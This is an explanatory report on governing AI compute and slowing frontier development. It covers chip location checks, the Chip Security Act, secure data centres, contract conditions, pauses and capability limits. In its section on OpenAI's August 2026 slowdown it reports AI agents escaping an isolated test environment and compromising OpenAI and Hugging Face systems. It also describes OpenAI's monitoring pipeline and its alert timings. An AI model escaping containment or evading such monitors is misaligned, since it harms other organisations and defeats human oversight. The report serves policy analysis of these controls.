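| 2.5 years | Start of 2030 | 9% | 30% | 66% |
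| 4 years | Mid-2031 | 0% | 8% | 20% |

Waiting another year would reduce the share of the stock that a law could reach. With a design time of two and a half years, a law passed in mid-2028 would reach 15% of the stock if sales stay flat and 40% at the ceiling. To reach half the stock, Congress would have had to act by early 2026 if sales stay flat, but has until early 2028 at the ceiling.

Leading developers tend to fill their new sites with the newest chips, so 30% of the stock could include most of the hardware that trains the best models. But anyone who wanted to avoid the feature could use older chips. In the flat case, 140 million H100-equivalents would lack it, nearly three times what the world has today.

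These figures also assume that the law covers every chip. About 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, so a law that covered only exports would reduce the 30% to about 8%.

### Location verification

Existing chips can show roughly where they are. A server at a known location sends a coded question to a chip, which signs its answer with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time until the answer arrives limits how far away the chip can be. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometers away, so it cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore. A slow answer proves little, because a busy network can also delay the answer from a nearby chip.

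According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update to add location verification to its chips. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s. Transformer cites estimates by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that the work could take as little as six months and would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would cost at most $12.5 million a year, a tiny fraction of what the chips cost.

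Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. On November 30, 2026, the company said it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out GPUs) based outside the United States to use it (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Even if each monitored GPU were as powerful as five H100s, they would make up only about 1% of the world's stock.

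Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date for its location verification tool. The tool relies on signed reports, which work only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Location checks based on response times are accurate to about 20 miles at best, so they cannot reliably distinguish between neighboring data centers.

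Location checks need only software, so a government could order them in early 2031 and probably have them running by the end of the year. But smugglers will not install an update on chips they already have. The checks work much better if exporters must switch them on before shipping the chips, so every year of delay adds chips that nobody can trace.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring something like this. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the two texts. The first version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require security mechanisms on exported chips, and the second gives it a year. The department also gets two years to assess better mechanisms and, if it chooses to require them, up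 to two more years to do so.

If the president signed the committee's version in December 2026, exported chips would need basic protection by December 2027. Any requirement for better protection could come as late as December 2030, so chips exported before 2031 might not have it.

The bill's chances improved on December 3, when Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it and two related bills to the annual defense bill. Politico called this "a significant endorsement", as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach the three bills, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The other two are the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict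 sales and servicing of chipmaking machines.

Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law soon. However, Nvidia successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure from last year's bill.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives privately told Congressman Bill Foster the company could meet them. Foster admits that they never put this in writing, but Nvidia's decision to require its own tool makes his account more believable.

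### Proving what a chip has computed

A government that wants to check a limit on training, including one in an international agreement, has to know what the chips have done as well as where they are. In one method Ansari describes, a chip's firmware regularly saves a copy of the model's parameters during training and computes a short fingerprint of each copy. The developer then gives inspectors its record of the training run. The inspectors repeat parts of the run on computers both sides trust and compare the results with fingerprints from a sample of chips. A fingerprint that matches nothing in the record suggests the developer has hidden a run.

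The H100 already has some of the necessary parts. It has a secret key from the factory, checks that its firmware is genuine, and counts the operations it performs. But engineers designed the counters to find bugs, and an owner can access them through the firmware. Large training runs use many thousands of chips, and Ansari writes that the protected mode of such GPUs, which hides data even from the chip's owner, does not yet work across many chips at once.

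A stronger version needs extra hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks how the chip is used. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its keys or disable the chip. The device could also prove how much computing a training run used without revealing the model.

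Nobody has built a version of on-chip counting or proof of training that governments could rely on. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative" and placed these two in the third step, for plausible ideas without working prototypes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns of "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges" in relying on the chip itself.

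Owners could instead fit a device next to existing chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a device for checking location would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. A device that also checks computation might take longer, but if it took the same time, a project that began in mid-2027 would finish between mid-2029 and mid-2030. To finish by the end of 2031, the project would have to start by the end of 2028 if it took three years, or by the end of 2029 if it took two.

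Before 2031, this looks more promising than waiting for new chips, because it could cover old ones too. Governments would have to find the chips first. The five hyperscalers own most of the world's AI computing power, and their chips would be much easier to find than smuggled chips or those at secret sites.

Designers could also add the circuits to new chips now and leave them switched off. Ansari describes a proposal to spread 10,000 security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, across a chip. Together they would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. Collingridge recommended cheap options like this one.

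### Remote limits on use

A chip could also be designed to stop or slow down unless someone outside keeps renewing its permission to run. Under a proposal called offline licensing, the chip receives a signed license for a fixed number of operations, counts them down as it works, and needs a new license when they run out. In one version, a chip without a license drops to 1% of its normal speed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this a "pause button" because it could stop large training runs even after the chips are in use.

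Manufacturers would first have to build a kill switch into the chips, so the dates for new chip designs apply. A mandate in mid-2027 would reach 30% of the stock in the flat case, but there is no sign of one. Supporters of the Chip Security Act say its text cannot be read as requiring a kill switch (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, *The Chip Security Act*). Nvidia opposes remote shutdown altogether (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). Foster plans a bill in 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to have a license to operate, verified before they could connect.

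Nvidia has a point, because whoever held or stole the signing keys could stop a large part of the world's computing at once. Some proposals would divide the keys among several governments, but Ansari says nobody has worked out the details. Leaving the feature switched off would not remove this risk, so the case for including it in advance is much weaker than the case for proof of computation.

Another idea is to limit how fast chips can exchange data outside a small approved group, so that nobody can combine them into a giant cluster. But startups have already pretrained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are far smaller than the leading ones, but the method is improving, and a limit built into chips designed in 2027 would still have to work against the training methods used in 2031.

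### Data centers that can resist a state

A developer cannot recall a stolen model, just as it cannot recall an open-weight one. The intelligence service of a large country can bribe staff, tamper with equipment before delivery, or pick up signals that leak from a building. Ordinary company security is not designed for such attackers.

One strong defense against model theft is to limit how fast data can leave a site. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but would need almost four months at 100 kilobytes per second. A site that only trains models or does research could work under such a limit, but one that serves millions of customers could not. A developer might therefore secure one or two sites for its most sensitive models rather than securing every site.

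Shielding against leaked signals, solid separation between tenants and checks on the origin of every cooling controller are much easier to plan before construction, while an owner can add guards, access rules and encryption to a finished building. Construction takes one to two years, so a site that opens at the end of 2031 needs these plans by the end of 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI's five largest planned sites are already under construction, so their owners would mostly have to retrofit these measures.

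Some protection against model theft has to be built into the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the countries that produce the latest AI chips could require features that make models harder to steal. A protected mode that works across a whole cluster would let a model's parameters stay encrypted everywhere outside the chips. If this mode needs a new design, it has the same 2027 deadline as other chip features.

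Theft of models already on sale matters little while open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, though that gap may grow. Theft matters more for models that companies keep to themselves, particularly ones that speed up AI research or find software flaws.

### Conditions in contracts

A supplier can add conditions to a contract without changing the chip, and Nvidia has shown how quickly this can happen when the product is scarce. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company told foreign cloud companies that at least 51% of their revenue had to come from outside China. Nvidia also asks neoclouds for customer lists before it allocates chips, and can take chips back if a data center is late (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*).

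Buyers have little choice but to accept Nvidia's conditions. A sales executive at an Nvidia partner with customers in Malaysia told Martin that if using Fleet Intelligence helps them get chips, "by all means, we're going to do it". So far the conditions concern China and smuggling, and none limits what a model may do. But lenders, utilities and governments could attach safety conditions in the same way.

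| Agreement | Possible condition | When the chance passes |
|---|---|---|
| Power connection | A security standard, or reports on the chips installed | End of 2027 for most US sites opening at the end of 2031 |
| Public loans, land and tax breaks | Inspections, protection against weight theft | At signing, or at the next renewal |
| Export license | Location checks, customer screening | With each new license |
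| Insurance | Outside security audits | At each renewal, usually yearly |
| Cloud contract | Encryption keys that only the tenant controls, audits | At signing, then often not for about five years |

Export licenses are the furthest along. A US rule in force since November 19, 2026 requires a license for overseas data centers that supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies based in China. That is about 760 H100 chips, at roughly 15,800 points each. Data centers already above the limit have until February 17, 2027 to comply, so the government can impose conditions on existing hardware too.

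Safety conditions on power connections must be decided first. Texas already makes large users accept power cuts when electricity is short, so it could add a security requirement in a similar way. But a utility cannot judge whether a data center could stop a foreign spy, so someone else would have to certify the site. A state that acted alone might also lose projects to its neighbors, which is a good reason to set the requirement nationally.

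Lenders will have the most influence in 2027 and 2028, when the hyperscalers are likely to depend most on outside money. The investors behind Anthropic's TPUs release their money in about 16 stages, and similar deals could require a security audit before each stage. Insurers are less likely to help, because they have little experience with what a stolen model costs and often exclude the most serious attacks by states.

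Cloud contracts may be the most practical way to require these measures, because a developer that rents computing power has its own reasons to protect its models. Anthropic, for example, runs models at Colossus 1, which belongs to a direct competitor. But there is little time to negotiate safety terms. OpenAI's contract with Oracle starts in 2027 and reportedly lasts about five years, so terms left out of it might have to wait until 2032.

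### Tampering, surveillance and lost sales

Someone with physical access to a chip can try to defeat its protection. A smuggler who extracted the secret key could copy it to a device at the permitted address, which would then answer in the chip's place. Researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, a protected area in Intel's ordinary processors. Ansari replies that chips only need to make tampering visible, as nuclear inspectors' seals do. This works against smugglers, who would have to open thousands of chips and keep inspectors away, but less well against a government that refuses inspections. A single software flaw could also expose a whole generation of chips at once.

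Foreign customers may also fear surveillance. In 2025, Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and the company answered that they contain no backdoors. Location checks don't require a backdoor, and they reveal a chip's approximate location but nothing about the data it processes. Proof of computation is more intrusive. Its designers hope to hide the model from inspectors, but nobody has yet shown that this works for a full-size training run.

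If customers distrust American chips, they could turn to Huawei. For now they would find little to buy, because Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and is short of memory. The risk will grow as Chinese production does, which is a reason to introduce the cheap measures early. Requiring the same features from every American designer would at least prevent Nvidia's customers from avoiding them by switching to Google or Amazon.

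The concern about false confidence is harder to answer. A location check can correctly show that a chip is in Malaysia while a Chinese company uses it over the internet. The Chip Security Act would also accept periodic audits in place of technical checks, and Rehman points out that an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move the chips back in time. Surprise inspections would fix that without changing the hardware, but someone would have to fund the inspectors, and the US agency that enforces export controls has very few people for the job.

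## Which safety measures can still work once the hardware is running?

A company that has paid for a gigawatt of AI chips can still decide each day how to use them. It can move them from training new models to serving customers, or from making models more capable to checking whether they are safe, without changing the data center. Most safety measures of this kind take days to months to introduce, so they don't have to be settled before the hardware arrives. But they are also easy to reverse, and most depend on companies that could fall behind competitors by adopting them.

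| Decision | Who makes it | Time to change it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for safety research | Developer | Days to weeks | Fewer experiments on capability |
| Monitoring of internal use | Developer | Weeks | About a fifth more computing for the monitored work |
| Release conditions | Developer, sometimes a regulator | Days | Lost sales |
| Pace of training | Developer | Days | Lost ground to competitors |
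| Outside evaluation | Developer, or lawmakers | Weeks to months | Staff time and the risk of leaks |
| Liability | Courts and lawmakers | Years | Damages after something has gone wrong |

### Computing power for safety research

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind, committing 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. Nobody outside the company could enforce the promise, and OpenAI dissolved the research team less than a year later. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to its share.

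Even if OpenAI had kept its word, the computing capacity it promised would soon have been a small share of its total. The company's data centers had almost ten times as much power at the end of 2025 as two years earlier, so a fifth of its 2023 capacity was about 2% of its 2025 capacity. A useful commitment would therefore have to be a share of the computing capacity the developer uses each year.

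Using more computing power for safety would set back a developer's other work only modestly while computing power is growing this fast. A developer that raised safety's share of its computing power from 2% to 10% would have 8% less for everything else. If its computing power triples every year, it would make up that loss in about a month.

Checking such a commitment is harder, because much safety research also improves the product. Training a model to be honest about what it has done makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could count ordinary product work towards its target. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) wants outside assessors to start measuring now how developers divide their computing power, as groundwork for a possible pause.

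### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

In July 2026, AI agents escaped their isolated environment while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access.

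On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a different model it was developing. Its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards for such a model during development as well as before release. OpenAI therefore slowed work on Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many Astra experiments were waiting for more secure computers. OpenAI moved safety research to those computers first.

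OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Small detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each word fragment. Suspicious cases go to more thorough automated systems, which examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole session. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

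Monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers. OpenAI reportedly pays Oracle $13 billion a year per gigawatt. At that price, if a gigawatt were used only for monitored inference and its monitoring, the monitoring would cost about $2.2 billion a year. This is expensive, but a company whose computing power triples every year grows by 20% in two months.

The episode is good evidence that a developer can stop part of its training within days and greatly expand its monitoring within weeks, without new chips or a new law. It is weaker evidence that a developer will do so before anything goes wrong, since OpenAI acted after its agents had attacked another company. OpenAI has not published how many dangerous actions the monitoring catches, and an agent can do a lot of damage in half an hour. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can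 reject its advice, and a board committee only oversees their decisions.

Competitors did not have to follow. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that Anthropic saw no need to pause.

### Outside evaluators and liability

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the law require developers to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some, and a White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

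Embedding evaluators inside AI companies makes sense because models change so quickly. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, about as long as Google needed to get from pretraining Gemini 4 to selling it, so an evaluator who arrives after training will often report after the release. An embedded evaluator can follow the training and check whether the company keeps its promises about monitoring and computing power. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also remove them, and access alone does not let them stop anything.

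Liability does not depend on a company's consent. Under existing US law, someone harmed by a developer's carelessness can sue for damages. Amodei argues that complying with future AI rules should not protect companies from such claims, and that liability should supplement regulation rather than replace it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees because the incentives "do not line up". For instance, a company can lose no more than it owns, but a disaster could do far more damage than that to the public.

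California sued OpenAI on November 16, four months after the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A final judgment could take years, and by then OpenAI will have replaced the models involved several times. But the prospect of damages may affect developers sooner, because their lawyers and insurers will want evidence of reasonable care.

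### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

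Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project is more skeptical. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate comes from a model in which progress depends on effective computing power, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of algorithms. Most of this progress continues when one pretraining run is delayed, because Anthropic's researchers can keep experimenting with help from its existing AI models. The delayed run can use whatever they discover in the meantime, so the company recovers almost all of the six weeks.

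The estimate leaves out what Anthropic does with the time and whether other developers will copy the delay or use it to catch up. If better security prevents a theft of the model's weights, the delay could be worth far more than three days. The delay may also be smaller than it looks. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and needed its chips for post-training anyway, which outsiders cannot check.

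A second measure, delaying the use of new models in AI research, would probably have more effect. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. The delay targets the loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces the next model.

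The table shows how long such waits would delay three milestones if companies applied them throughout the period of rapid progress. The first two columns of estimates come from Lifland. The last comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, for which Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model themselves.

| Waiting period | Superhuman AI researcher | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
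|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

A 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. This is longer than the wait itself because developers have to wait again for each new model. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is still short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had earlier argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

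All these figures depend heavily on how quickly AI learns to do research. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) changes one disputed assumption in a model derived from the same source, so that AI improves slowly at judging which results matter in the real world. In the changed model, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027. That 20-month delay is far longer than any of the proposed waits.

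A waiting period before a developer uses a new model internally is fairly easy to check. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the developer send an auditor a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, then use the model only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The developer could keep training the model in the meantime, so its hardware would not sit idle. The auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, for example to stop another AI that was already doing damage.

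### Limits on how capable AI may become

OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits to AI capability. On November 23, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

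The limits could rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026)). If a model gives the pieces that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives the correct next piece of text a 25% chance every time has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. Developers can often predict a large pretraining run's perplexity from smaller runs, so they could tell in advance whether the large run would cross a limit.

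Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

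Kaplan's objections seem right, at least for a limit that uses perplexity alone. Such a limit could have missed much of the progress from reasoning models, because that progress came largely from new post-training methods. A developer could also get around the limit by making a model worse at predicting the test texts without making it less useful. Even if no developer does this, comparing their models takes some care, because developers divide text into pieces of different lengths.

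Any limit of this kind also needs someone to decide when the safeguards are good enough. Lifland thinks such decisions would be disputed because the science of risk assessment is too immature, and prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Computing power is easier to measure, but a fixed cap gets weaker as algorithms improve, so regulators would have to keep lowering it.

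### Could companies or countries agree to slow down?

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. It warns that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to coordinate a slowdown. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, explains the pressure with an example. Suppose a company believes AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if the company builds it first and a 60% chance if someone else does. Stopping alone would lower the odds. But if a joint slowdown raised them to 90%, every company that thought this way would prefer it, as long as it could trust the others to take part.

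That trust is easier to establish because the chip supply is concentrated. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced processors, five American companies own most of the computing power, and the largest data centers are visible in satellite images. Governments could therefore estimate how much computing power each large party has and notice if someone started building a big new site. Satellite images can't show whether a data center is being used to train a new model or to serve customers. Embedded evaluators could check this at cooperating companies without new hardware, but rival states would probably insist on verification devices that do not exist yet.

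Contracts for computing power make a long halt in training expensive but matter less for a short pause. At OpenAI's reported price, a gigawatt costs about $1.5 billion for six weeks. A developer loses that money only if the chips sit idle, and it can usually use them to run existing models for customers. If every developer stopped training for two years, the extra capacity would push down the price of inference just as investors lost their main reason to lend. Companies with large payments due would then press hard to end the halt.

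Competition law is a more immediate obstacle to a private deal. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete to clean diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. In the United States, competitors that illegally agree to hold back a technology can owe their victims three times the damage. AI companies would argue that their agreement protected the public, but in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument from engineers who had banned competitive bidding.

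A company can lawfully slow down on its own, and lawmakers can require all companies to slow down or exempt a safety agreement from competition law. OpenAI now proposes that developers act jointly, alongside government measures that change their incentives and help with monitoring. This is more realistic than a purely private deal, but the agreement would depend on federal bills, which are moving slowly.

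An American agreement would still leave out China. Lifland believes making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate with China. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as the competition allowed. Amodei also wants international coordination, but he rejects a pause and thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

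Time may be short for either plan. Jurkovic thinks that in many scenarios, avoiding a catastrophe will require a pause or a very strong slowdown within 6 to 12 months, and that the most promising ways to get one are to pressure the developers and California's government. Even if that timeline is too pessimistic, a treaty that took three years to negotiate could arrive after AI had taken over much of AI development.

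### Is AI development inevitable?

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, lists valuable technologies that people have slowed or avoided, including nuclear power, human cloning, geoengineering and some vaccines. She was answering the claim that people always develop a technology if it is valuable enough. Many people start from that claim when they argue that none of these safety measures can work because someone will build more powerful AI anyway.

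Most of these examples promised their developers far less money than AI does. Human cloning, for instance, never had customers on the scale of OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Nuclear power is a better comparison, because American utilities canceled so many of the reactors they had ordered. But high costs were a major reason, so the cancellations do not prove that a society can give up a technology while it is still very profitable.

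The next step in the argument is that if one developer stops, another will soon take its place. This is plausible for a single American company, whose competitors are only months behind, but less convincing for the United States as a whole, because China cannot quickly make enough chips to replace the American share. Grace points out that a race towards something that might kill the winner is not worth winning. A competitor that understands the danger has its own reasons to be careful, so it may be easier to persuade than the word "race" suggests.

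Believers in inevitability also doubt that so many parties could coordinate. Grace replies that useful restraint does not require a world government or everyone's consent. For example, biologists paused some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 and resumed them under safety guidelines. AI developers have much more money at stake than the biologists did, but they depend on a few chip suppliers, and a thousand of their own employees have asked for the means to slow down.

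One opponent of a pause disagrees with the last claim, that a delay changes nothing because progress will resume afterwards. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, argues that recent progress depends on an investment boom, that a pause would frighten investors away, and that humanity might then never build superintelligence. wolajacy considers that worse than a moderate risk of extinction. If wolajacy is right about investment, continued progress depends on decisions that investors and governments can still change.

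wolajacy probably overstates how fragile the boom is, since customers would keep paying for existing models during a pause, and the data centers and chip factories would still be there afterwards. But a pause in 2027 could reduce new investment much as a financial crash would, so it would change more than the date of the next model.
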